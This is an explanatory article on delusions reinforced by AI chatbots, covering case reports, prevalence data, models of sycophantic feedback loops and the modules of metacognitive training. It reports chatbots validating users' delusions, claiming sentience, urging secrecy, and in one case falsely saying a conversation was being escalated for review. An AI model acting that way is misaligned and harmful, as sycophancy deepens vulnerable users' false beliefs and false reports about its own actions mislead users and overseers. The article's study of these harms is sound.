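# Metacognitive training as protection against false beliefs reinforced by chatbots

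## What chatbot-reinforced delusions are and how often they are seen

A chatbot-reinforced delusion is a delusion that grows or becomes more fixed while a person uses an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT. The popular name, "AI psychosis", is not a diagnosis. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, warned of the possibility in a 2023 editorial. Journalists began to collect cases in 2025, and clinicians have since published a few case reports and some counts from hospital records.

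Allan Brooks's case is unusually well documented because the transcripts survive. Over nearly a month in the spring of 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler worked through more than a million words of the exchange for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the chatbot's messages. Brooks eventually realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the episode to OpenAI. The chatbot falsely replied that it was escalating the conversation for review.

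Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Ragy Girgis, a Columbia University psychiatrist interviewed in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, describes four main kinds of symptom, any one of which is enough to count as psychosis: delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and disorganised behaviour. The chatbot cases consist almost entirely of delusions. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with strong conviction despite clear contrary evidence. The two standard diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, both treat this fixedness as central to the definition, and the ICD-11 adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture.

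Conviction is how sure someone is that a belief is true, from 0 to 100%. Girgis uses the word "delusion" only for beliefs held with 100% conviction, and counts anything below that as an unusual idea or a weakened ("attenuated") delusion. Unusual ideas held with partial conviction are very common, and probably everyone has some. Delusion-prone people have unusual beliefs or suspicions more often than most, whether or not they have a diagnosis.

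Chatbots contribute to delusions mainly through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and validate users whether or not they are right. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that when an assistant risked distorting a user's view of reality, the risk usually came from validating what the user already believed rather than from inventing facts.

Metacognitive training (MCT), a programme by the psychologists Steffen Moritz and Todd Woodward, teaches people with psychosis about the thinking biases behind delusions, such as making confident decisions on very little evidence. People consider it for chatbot-reinforced delusions because it targets a person's certainty, which a sycophantic chatbot increases.

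Trials of such programmes usually report an effect size (g or d), the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. An effect size of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If patients' conviction ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect size of 0.4 would mean the trained group ended up, on average, 10 points less sure than the comparison group.

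### How many cases there are

In October 2026 Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, in Tennessee, published a review of the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 28 of these patients (0.013%) had psychosis that the researchers linked to chatbot use.

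*Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), a report in the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes the method in more detail. The researchers searched the records for AI-related words and kept the patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. They sorted the remaining 73 into three groups. In 28 patients, chatbot use had made symptoms worse. Another 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes. The other 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use.

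Of the 28 patients whose symptoms had worsened with chatbot use, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those whose use was harmless and 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. The patients who had worsened were also younger. Their histories of psychiatric admission, medication and suicide attempts did not differ significantly from the others', though with groups this small the study could easily have missed a difference. Sheffield attributes the higher share of first episodes to people in early psychosis having strange experiences and being "hungry for answers", which they can get from a chatbot at any hour.

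Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a documented sycophancy problem. The timing could equally reflect a more flattering model doing more harm, more people using chatbots, or clinicians learning to ask about chatbot use. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

The 0.013% figure is a share of everyone who received mental health care at one medical centre, including people who had never used a chatbot, so it does not measure the risk of using one. It counts only patients whose clinicians mentioned the chatbot in their notes. It leaves out anyone who became delusional for a month at home and recovered there, or who went to a different hospital. To measure the rate among heavy users, meaning people who talk with a chatbot for long periods on most days, researchers would have to recruit such users, follow them over time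 and compare them with similar people who use chatbots less. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Echo Chamber of One* that nobody has good figures on the many intensive users who come to no apparent harm.

OpenAI can see the conversations themselves, and its figure is larger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number of weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share had stayed the same, about 630,000 people a week would show such possible signs.

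This figure also doesn't measure the rate of chatbot-reinforced delusions. OpenAI's detection system flags signs of illness whatever their cause, and the company accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Many of the users flagged correctly would presumably have been ill anyway. Girgis puts the risk of schizophrenia in the general population at about 1%, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many with psychosis. The denominator again includes every user, even those who asked only one everyday question.

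Clinicians' impressions also differ. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories, but he says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that it never came. The Vanderbilt team started its search because clinicians there had noticed more patients with AI-related delusions. Both impressions could be accurate. Twenty-four cases in the 23 months after GPT-4o's release is about one a month across a large medical centre, which one psychiatrist might notice and another might not. The true rate among heavy users is unknown and could be well above either published percentage.

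### Trigger, amplifier or theme

Torous and two co-authors have proposed sorting cases by what the chatbot does in them, and the Vanderbilt team used the same four roles.

| Role | What the chatbot does | Vanderbilt cases (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst (trigger) | Sets off symptoms in someone who had none | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that already exist | 18 |
| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 1 |
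| Object (theme) | Is what the delusion is about | 6 |

Torous illustrates the theme role with a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably develop even without the chatbot. His example of the amplifier is someone who is managing a diagnosed illness well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night and they stop seeing people. Taking the chatbot away might help this person a good deal. His example of co-authorship is the British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged the plan.

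Torous thinks true triggering is very rare, and the Vanderbilt count of three is consistent with that, but the boundary between trigger and amplifier is blurry. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, yet the researchers rated only three cases as triggered, so they must have placed at least 14 first-episode patients in other categories. Presumably most of these patients had milder symptoms before they were diagnosed. Torous's definition of an amplifier requires a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which many of them can't have had. The rating system has no clinical validation, and clinicians' notes may contain little information about what came first.

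Heavy chatbot use may also sometimes be an early sign of psychosis rather than a cause, suggests Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* People who are becoming psychotic, he says, may use chatbots more and talk to them about their delusions. He compares this to a patient of his with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania but don't cause it.

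The best evidence that chatbot use can trigger delusions is the case of a Danish man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. His psychiatrists described the case in a preprint in August 2026. He had started using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis. About three months before he was admitted to hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that the chatbot knew him. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and had a method of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT confirmed these ideas, linked them to the news and urged him to keep them from people who would not understand. He contacted politicians and spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament before his family took him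 to an emergency department.

His psychiatrists concluded that the chatbot helped cause his illness. The order of events partly supports this, since he uploaded the diary several weeks before his family noticed a change in him. But he was also under heavy strain, with both parents seriously ill and a close relative dying, and his final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Young adults who have never used a chatbot can also have a first manic episode. The authors acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened without ChatGPT. The case makes it plausible that a chatbot can trigger such an episode, but it can't show how often this happens.

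He told staff in the emergency department that some of his ideas had come up in correspondence with ChatGPT, but nobody followed it up. The chatbot's role emerged only about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. Studies that depend on clinicians' notes will miss or misjudge patients like him. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and a full-time job, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. Girgis holds that a delusion becomes irreversible once conviction reaches 100%, which would mean training could do little after that point. This man's recovery suggests that the rule is too strict, at least for delusions that arise in mania.

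### Whether it is a separate condition

Psychiatrists disagree about whether such cases deserve a separate diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues set out both sides. In favour, they argue that a recognised diagnosis would prompt clinicians to ask about chatbots, much as the listing of gaming disorder drew attention to problem gaming. It would also give researchers agreed criteria for counting cases and put pressure on AI companies. It might lead to specific treatments, including reality-testing exercises in which patients check a chatbot's claims against evidence.

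The reported cases involve delusions, often grandiose ones, with few hallucinations and little of the jumbled speech seen in schizophrenia. People have long had delusions about radios and televisions, but those devices could not respond to a person and help elaborate the delusion, as a chatbot can.

One objection to the term "AI psychosis" is that it implies chatbots cause psychosis, which nobody has shown. Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis" for this reason. Existing diagnoses may also cover these cases well, with psychiatrists noting chatbot use as a contributing stress, as they would a bereavement or a drug. The evidence for a distinctive pattern of symptoms comes mostly from news stories and single case reports, which are most likely to cover dramatic cases. A label centred on psychosis could also draw attention away from other harms, such as repeated reassurance-seeking in obsessive-compulsive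 disorder.

On present evidence, sceptics of a new diagnosis have the stronger case. Most arguments for the diagnosis are that it would be useful, but clinicians can get much of that benefit by asking every patient about chatbots and recording the answer. The Danish man fitted an existing diagnosis once his psychiatrist had read the chat log. For designing an intervention, the chatbot's role matters more than the name of the condition.

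### Three groups an intervention might aim at

Patients who already have a psychotic disorder are the easiest to reach because they have clinicians, and Moritz and Woodward designed metacognitive training for them. Chatbots may strengthen these patients' delusions, but Girgis suspects that the most common harm is a chatbot persuading someone to stop their medication, which gets less press than delusional spirals. An intervention limited to existing patients would come too late for people like the 17 at Vanderbilt who were in their first episode.

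Prevention might achieve most among delusion-prone people without a diagnosis, since their beliefs are still open to some doubt. Many of them are young. The University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice, and these are the peak years for the onset of psychosis. Delusion-prone people are hard to find before they are diagnosed. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire on problematic chatbot use, which asks, for instance, whether a person believes that the chatbot has real feelings or understands them better than anyone else.

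Heavy users as a whole are the largest group, and most of them will probably never develop a delusion. Suppose, for illustration, that one heavy user in 1,000 develops a delusion in a given year and that a training course prevents half of these cases. Two thousand people would then have to take the course to prevent one case. That could be worthwhile, but only if the course were short, cheap and harmless. A trial would need many thousands of participants to detect the benefit.

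## How a chatbot strengthens a false belief

A false belief can grow in a chatbot conversation through a feedback loop. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user becomes a little surer. The user's next message is bolder, which gives the chatbot more to agree with. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, call this bidirectional belief amplification. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric name for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other.

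In one example, a user tells a chatbot that their team at work went to lunch without them and that it felt intentional. If the chatbot answers that the user is right to trust their instincts, the user seems to have a second opinion, although the chatbot has no information about the team beyond what the user typed. When the user returns the next day with a curt email from a colleague, the chatbot can connect it to the lunch.

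### A model of the loop

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether only poor reasoners get caught in this loop. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that after every reply she changes her confidence by exactly the amount probability theory prescribes. She is unsure about one yes-or-no fact, H. In the paper's example, H = 1 means vaccines are safe and H = 0 means they are dangerous. In every simulation, the truth is H = 1.

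Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two data points about H, which might be two of the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false belief.
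3. The bot reports one data point. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two data points at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

In the basic version, the user is naive and assumes that the bot always reports impartially. She expects a reply supporting the false belief 3/5 of the time if the belief is right and 2/5 of the time if it is wrong. Each supporting reply therefore multiplies her odds on the belief by 1.5, and each opposing reply divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, her confidence in the belief rises to 60% after one supporting reply, 69% after two and 77% after three. Once supporting replies outnumber opposing ones by 12, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130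 to 1, which is just over 99%. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if she passes 99% within 100 rounds. A real person that confident might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

An impartial bot rarely takes her that far. Only 40% of its replies support the false belief, so the chance that supporting replies ever outnumber opposing ones by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A sycophantic bot's replies depend on what she already believes. With π = 0.5, 45% of them support the false belief when she is undecided, 50% when she is 60% confident in it, and 65% when she is 90% confident. So once she is more than 60% confident, the next reply is more likely than not to increase her confidence.

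The same process can also move the user quickly towards the truth. The simulated users tended to split into two groups, one nearly certain of the truth and the other nearly certain of the false belief. The bot only agrees with the user's latest message, without aiming to persuade her of anything.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Even at π = 0.1, significantly more users spiralled into false belief than with an impartial bot. At π = 1 half of them did, because every reply echoed the user and the first opinion she stated settled the outcome. A bot that made up replies at random, without regard to the user's opinion, also caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of π above zero, so agreement does harm beyond that of false information alone.

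### Two remedies in the model

As a possible remedy, Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that could report only true data points but could choose which of its two to mention. Naive users spiralled less often with this bot than with one that could also say false things, but still significantly more often than with an impartial bot, even at π = 0.1.

A chatbot can mislead a user with true statements. When she voices the false belief, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true data points supports it, and a bot that always flatters will report that one. An impartial bot would report a supporting fact only 40% of the time. Flattery does no net harm while the user is undecided, because she voices the true belief just as often and the bot then picks facts that support it. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the false belief, most of the facts she hears will support it.

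The other remedy is to tell users about sycophancy. The informed user in the model knows how a sycophantic bot picks its replies but doesn't know π, so she estimates it from the conversation while also working out H. She spirals far less often than the naive user. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, points out that the chart of her results stops at 1.5%, while the naive user's runs to 60%. For π from 0.1 to 0.5, she still spirals significantly more often than an informed user with an impartial bot. At higher values, she quickly notices the flattery and stops trusting the bot.

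When Chandra and colleagues combined the remedies, the rate of spirals still exceeded the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher. With informed users, the truthful bot caused more spirals than the one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

The paper stresses that neither remedy is a complete cure, and that a small risk matters when a billion people use chatbots. Still, the fall from as much as 50% to below 1.5% is more striking. A perfectly calibrated reasoner is wrong up to 1% of the times she is 99% sure, so a rate near 1% doesn't mean she is reasoning badly.

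The more serious problem is that no real user resembles this idealized one, who knows the bot's exact strategy and keeps track of every probability. Allan Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but kept spiralling. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Experiments with real warnings, covered in a later section, better show how awareness can help people.

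### What the model leaves out

The model covers one yes-or-no fact. The user's only source of evidence is the bot, and she has no feelings about the bot or about being right. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model, adds the user's love of flattery and how genuine the sources are. In that model, opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional, and sycophancy above a critical threshold amplifies the user's initial leaning.

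Even odds are also a high starting point for a delusion. Few people would initially see a 50% chance that they are trapped in a false universe, which Torres came to believe. A user who began at 1% would need misleading replies to outnumber accurate ones by 23 instead of 12, and most of the early replies would push her away from the belief. The model explains how an open question can become a certainty better than how a bizarre idea becomes an open question. But a fluent, personal reply from a real chatbot may shift someone's odds by much more than a factor of 1.5. Nobody has measured that factor in people who became delusional.

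Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how robust people could be. That seems too strong for the naive version of the reasoner, who is vulnerable because she trusts every reply. A stubborn person who ignored the chatbot would never spiral, though they wouldn't learn anything from it.

### An experiment with ordinary users

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested part of this mechanism on 557 people recruited online. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. A chatbot showed each participant the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind the sequence and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. It then did the same with a second and a third sequence. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but 2-4-6 suggests narrower rules, such as "increases by 2".

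The researchers randomly assigned participants to chatbots that picked the new sequences in different ways. For someone who had guessed "increases by 2", a confirming chatbot might show 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. Another chatbot chose sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers, regardless of the participant's guess. The default chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to show.

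| Sequences the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1's own choice | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth chatbot, which had instructions to praise participants but none about sequences, led 11.8% of them to the rule.

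People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random examples. Their results were statistically equivalent to those of people whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot raised its users' confidence by only 5.4 points, a small effect (effect size 0.24). The 62-point gap in confidence arose mainly because the random group became much less confident when they saw numbers that didn't fit their guess. The ordinary chatbot showed only examples that fitted, so its users missed that correction. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating (16%, against 2% in the confirming group), but that could not account for the gap.

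All the chatbots' examples were meant to follow the true rule, so this is a human counterpart to the bot that misleads by selection. Batista and Griffiths explain that such examples are worthless as evidence because an example the chatbot picked to fit a guess will fit whether or not the guess is right. They prove that if ideal reasoners treat such examples as independent evidence, each person grows surer of their first guess, while the group's average belief does not change.

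The task took about five minutes and nobody had anything at stake, so it can't show that the same thing happens with beliefs people care about. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) is closer in subject matter. In its four studies, participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. As the title indicates, chatbots can talk people into such theories. But those chatbots argued for an assigned position, whereas a sycophantic chatbot follows the user's.

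### What the chat logs show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of them came from a support group, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers used an AI model to label each one for 28 kinds of behaviour.

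More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. They commonly rephrased what the user had said, extended it and called it unique or historic. They sometimes explained away contrary evidence, which removes the kind of correction that the random sequences supplied in Batista and Griffiths's experiment.

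These figures need some caution because the labelling model's output matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The most common sycophantic behaviours also include summarising the user's point, which is often harmless. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that sycophancy was more frequent in these conversations than in ordinary ones.

The logs may also overstate what current chatbots do. Chandra and colleagues estimated π at roughly 50–70% from an earlier test of leading models. But according to Batista and Griffiths, the models in that test gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) report in *DelusionEval* that newer models still show some delusion-linked behaviour when researchers replay such conversations to them, but less than the original chatbots did.

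Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to study whether users or chatbots contribute more to the feedback loop. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, and found that 15% of users' messages and 29% of chatbots' messages did. They then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another, from either side, and how quickly the effect faded. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger effect.

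The strongest influence overall was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. A chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, so once it has called a theory a breakthrough, its later replies tend to stay consistent with that claim.

This analysis shows which messages tend to follow which, but it doesn't prove that one causes the other. A long conversation on a single delusional topic would produce runs of delusional messages from both sides even if neither influenced the other. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors could distort their estimates and that the experiment needed to settle the question would be unethical.

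### Isolation and companionship

Other people normally interrupt the loop. A friend who hears about the missed lunch might say that the team probably forgot, or ask what happened the last time. Dohnány and colleagues argue that heavy chatbot use can crowd out this everyday reality testing. A chatbot never rejects anyone and has no needs to negotiate, so a socially anxious person may come to prefer it, and then has fewer conversations in which someone might disagree. Two studies by OpenAI and MIT link high use to loneliness and emotional dependence, mostly among the most isolated participants. High use could contribute to these problems, or lonely people could turn to chatbots more.

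Companionship may also weaken scepticism, since people tend to trust a friend. All 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, and all of them treated it as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after romantic messages, which gives the chatbot more chances to reinforce a false belief. However, people who were already attached may simply have talked longer.

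There is little evidence that attachment makes people easier to persuade. Dohnány and colleagues cite a general-knowledge experiment in which people who saw the chatbot as intelligent changed their beliefs more, while seeing it as conscious mattered less. A user who sees ChatGPT as an intelligent tool could be as easy to persuade as one who sees it as a friend.

Dohnány and colleagues expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk, partly because they are prone to jumping to conclusions, or deciding with confidence on very little evidence. They also simulated 300 short conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side predicted more paranoia in the other's next message. The simulation involved no humans, and some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia, so it shows only that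 the loop can occur between two language models.

### Which links training could reach

Users can choose how they word a question. Batista and Griffiths describe research showing that people tend to look for cases that fit their hypothesis, for example by searching for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", without noticing the slant. Someone could learn to ask a chatbot the neutral question, or to ask for the best case against their idea. The number experiment can't show whether this would help, because participants couldn't propose or request their own sequences.

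Users also decide how much a reply should count. In the model, the naive user's only error is to treat the bot as impartial. Given that assumption, she weighs each reply correctly, and she doesn't jump to conclusions, since she needs 12 more replies for a view than against it before she is certain. Teaching her to gather more evidence before deciding would not protect her if she gathered it from the same chatbot. It might make things worse, because every extra round gives the bot another chance to agree with her. Training would have to teach people to ask where their evidence comes from, and to see that 12 agreeing replies from one chatbot are much weaker evidence than the agreement of 12 people who reached the same view separately.

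Some users also carry the feedback loop into new conversations. One of Moore and colleagues' participants asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into new chats. Training could teach users to make a habit of starting new chats without such a message. At least where the chatbot has no memory of past conversations, this could remove a major source of reinforcement if the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages matters as much as Mehta and colleagues estimate.

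Training can't change which facts the chatbot reports or leaves out, and a user who hears only true statements has little reason to suspect that anything is missing. When the informed user in the model works out that the bot is highly sycophantic, she stops believing it and stays near 50%, which protects her from false certainty but brings her no closer to the truth. To learn more, she would need evidence that doesn't depend on what she has just said, such as a colleague's account of the lunch or an expert's opinion of a theory. Batista and Griffiths's untrained participants did best with evidence of this kind.

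## What metacognitive training teaches, session by session

Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. In metacognitive training, people with psychosis practise it on puzzles that have nothing to do with their delusions. The group might look at a few fragments of a drawing, guess what it shows and say how sure they are. As more of the drawing appears, some of the confident guesses turn out to be wrong. The trainer then explains how habits like being too sure on little evidence can also contribute to a delusion. Participants can talk about their own experiences if they want to.

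Moritz, Andreou and colleagues call this a "back door approach" in *Sowing the seeds of doubt* (2014). They argue that the thinking biases behind delusions also appear when patients reason about neutral things. Someone who learns to doubt a hasty guess about a drawing may start to doubt a hasty conclusion about a neighbour. Trainers care less about right answers than about how sure people are of wrong ones. They avoid arguing with delusions, partly because some patients value them and they can support self-esteem. There is also some evidence that pointing out inconsistencies in patients' conclusions can damage their relationship with the therapist.

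The approach depends on people applying what they learn from pictures to their own lives. Moritz, Menon and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive training for psychosis (MCT)*, recall that some patients had trouble seeing the connection, so the developers added everyday examples and short case studies. At first the developers also avoided saying that the biases were linked to psychosis, for fear of insulting people. After a participant asked, "Why are we doing this?", they added an explanation to every module.

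### Therapies with similar names

Adrian Wells's metacognitive therapy has the same initials as metacognitive training but works differently. Moritz, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Metacognitive and cognitive-behavioral interventions for psychosis*, compare four approaches. Suppose a patient believes that the FBI is following him:

- In metacognitive training, he learns from neutral examples that people are often surer than their evidence justifies. The hope is that he will apply this to the FBI.
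- In Wells's metacognitive therapy, the therapist works on his worrying. He may believe, for instance, that worrying about the FBI stops them from catching him. He practises noticing such thoughts without engaging with them.
- In metacognitive reflection and insight therapy (MERIT), "metacognition" has a broader meaning: the ability to combine thoughts, feelings and experiences into a coherent sense of oneself and other people. The therapist helps him make sense of his life and its difficulties.
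- In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist discusses the belief itself and may encourage him to test it.

Only metacognitive training makes overconfidence its main target. Wells's approach might suit a different kind of heavy user, one who spends hours each night asking a chatbot about the same fear.

### The ten modules

*PERMEPSY* (Lamarca, Requejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the current programme as ten one-hour sessions, held once or twice a week for groups of three to ten people. The materials are free and available in 40 languages. Psychologists, nurses and occupational therapists can all run the groups. Each module stands alone, so people can join at any point. This is useful because many don't stay long. *Investigating the usefulness of a metacognitive training group programme for schizophrenia* (Howe and Brown, 2015) reports that 105 of the 164 people who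 attended groups at one English service came only once.

Module 1 covers attribution, or how people explain events. The group takes an event such as failing an exam and looks for possible causes in the person (too little revision), in other people (a harsh examiner) and in the circumstances (a noisy room). The lesson is to consider several causes before settling on one.

Modules 2 and 7 are about jumping to conclusions. Besides the fragmented drawings, participants see paintings and try to pick the correct title from four options, and many choose wrongly. They learn to gather more information before deciding, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences. The original slides also include the rumour that Paul McCartney had died and the story of a man who believed he was heir to the Prussian throne.

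In module 3, on changing beliefs, participants see the pictures of a cartoon strip in reverse order. After each new picture, they rate the same four explanations of the story again. Some strips are designed to mislead them at first. The exercise targets the bias against disconfirmatory evidence, the tendency to keep a first explanation after new facts contradict it. Participants learn to hold back strong judgements and revise their judgements as evidence comes in.

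This module comes closest to training belief flexibility, the ability to consider that one may be mistaken. *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, a review of earlier reviews, found that inflexibility had a medium-to-large association with patients' conviction but only a small one with their distress. But some of the studies measured inflexibility by asking patients about their own delusions. Those questions overlap with the measures of delusions, which makes the association look stronger.

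Modules 4 and 6 deal with empathy. Participants guess what people in photographs are feeling, and their first impression is often wrong. They also work out what a cartoon character believes, which means ignoring facts that they can see but the character can't. They learn that a facial expression is weak evidence of what someone feels or intends, and that some social situations have no clear answer.

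Module 5 is about memory. Participants study a busy scene, such as a beach, from which the designers have removed a couple of typical objects. Many people later remember a beach ball that was never there, because beaches usually have one. Participants learn to trust a memory less when it isn't vivid, and to look for other evidence.

The last three modules are more like ordinary cognitive therapy. In module 8, on mood, the group finds more constructive alternatives to depressive thoughts such as "I always fail". In module 9, on self-esteem, participants look at which parts of their lives are going well. Module 10 covers stigma, including how to tell other people about the illness. The developers added modules 9 and 10 because patients wanted help with emotional problems too.

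Participants also get two cards to carry. Lemmers-Jansen and Moritz, in *A practice-oriented review on effectiveness of metacognitive training (MCT) for psychosis*, describe a yellow card with three questions for moments when a situation feels threatening or insulting. Participants use them to consider what the evidence is, whether there are other ways of seeing the situation, and whether they are overreacting even if they are right. On a red card, they write down whom to call in a crisis.

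### The beads task and its critics

Psychologists usually measure jumping to conclusions with the beads task. So, Chan and colleagues (2015) describe it in detail in *Metacognitive training for delusions (MCTd)*. There are two jars of 100 beads each. In the original version, one holds 85 beads of one colour and 15 of another, such as orange and black, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter tells participants that the beads will come one at a time from just one of the jars, and that each bead goes back in before the next draw. Participants can see as many beads as they like before naming the jar. By convention, anyone who decides after one or two beads has jumped to a conclusion.

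Before the first draw, both jars are equally likely. An orange bead has an 85% chance of coming up if the jar is mostly orange and a 15% chance if it is mostly black. One orange bead therefore makes the mostly orange jar 85% likely. After two orange beads, the probability is

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 97%.

Someone who decides at this point will be right 97 times out of 100. Deciding then still counts as jumping to conclusions, though it is hardly reckless in a game with nothing at stake.

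In a harder version, the jars are split 60:40. After two beads of the same colour, the likelier jar has only a 69% chance of being the right one, so someone who decides then will be wrong about three times in ten. Each bead multiplies the odds by 1.5. The naive user in Chandra and colleagues' model gives each chatbot reply the same weight. The probability doesn't reach 97% until one colour leads by nine beads.

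The largest test of whether the task measures a bias comes from EU-GEI, a study of psychosis in five European countries and Brazil. Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues (2021), in *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*, gave the 60:40 version to 817 patients in their first psychotic episode and 1,294 people from the general population. After adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and country, patients asked for 1.4 fewer beads on average. Adjusting for IQ as well shrank the gap to 0.3 beads, which could easily be chance. IQ accounted for 79% of the original difference. Patients with more delusions did not decide any sooner than other patients.

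These results suggest that patients' hasty decisions mostly reflect general difficulty with thinking tasks rather than a specific bias that produces delusions. The study can't settle this, because the researchers gave the IQ test and the beads task during the same illness, and acute psychosis might lower performance on both. Each person also did the beads task only once, and the first two beads were different colours, so anyone who stopped there had learned nothing about the jar. Even an ideal reasoner who kept drawing would have been at most 92% sure, after 14 beads, and only 84% sure after all 20.

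Other critics question how researchers run the task. Participants may stop early because they are bored or have misunderstood the instructions. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* points out that of 35 studies in one meta-analysis, only three clearly reported the test conditions and 13 gave no information about them. If patients did the task on a noisy ward and healthy volunteers did it in a quiet laboratory, the setting could explain part of the difference. *Psychotic‐Like Reasoning Styles in Patients With Borderline Personality Disorder* notes that newer experiments, including some by Moritz, have cast further doubt on the bias.

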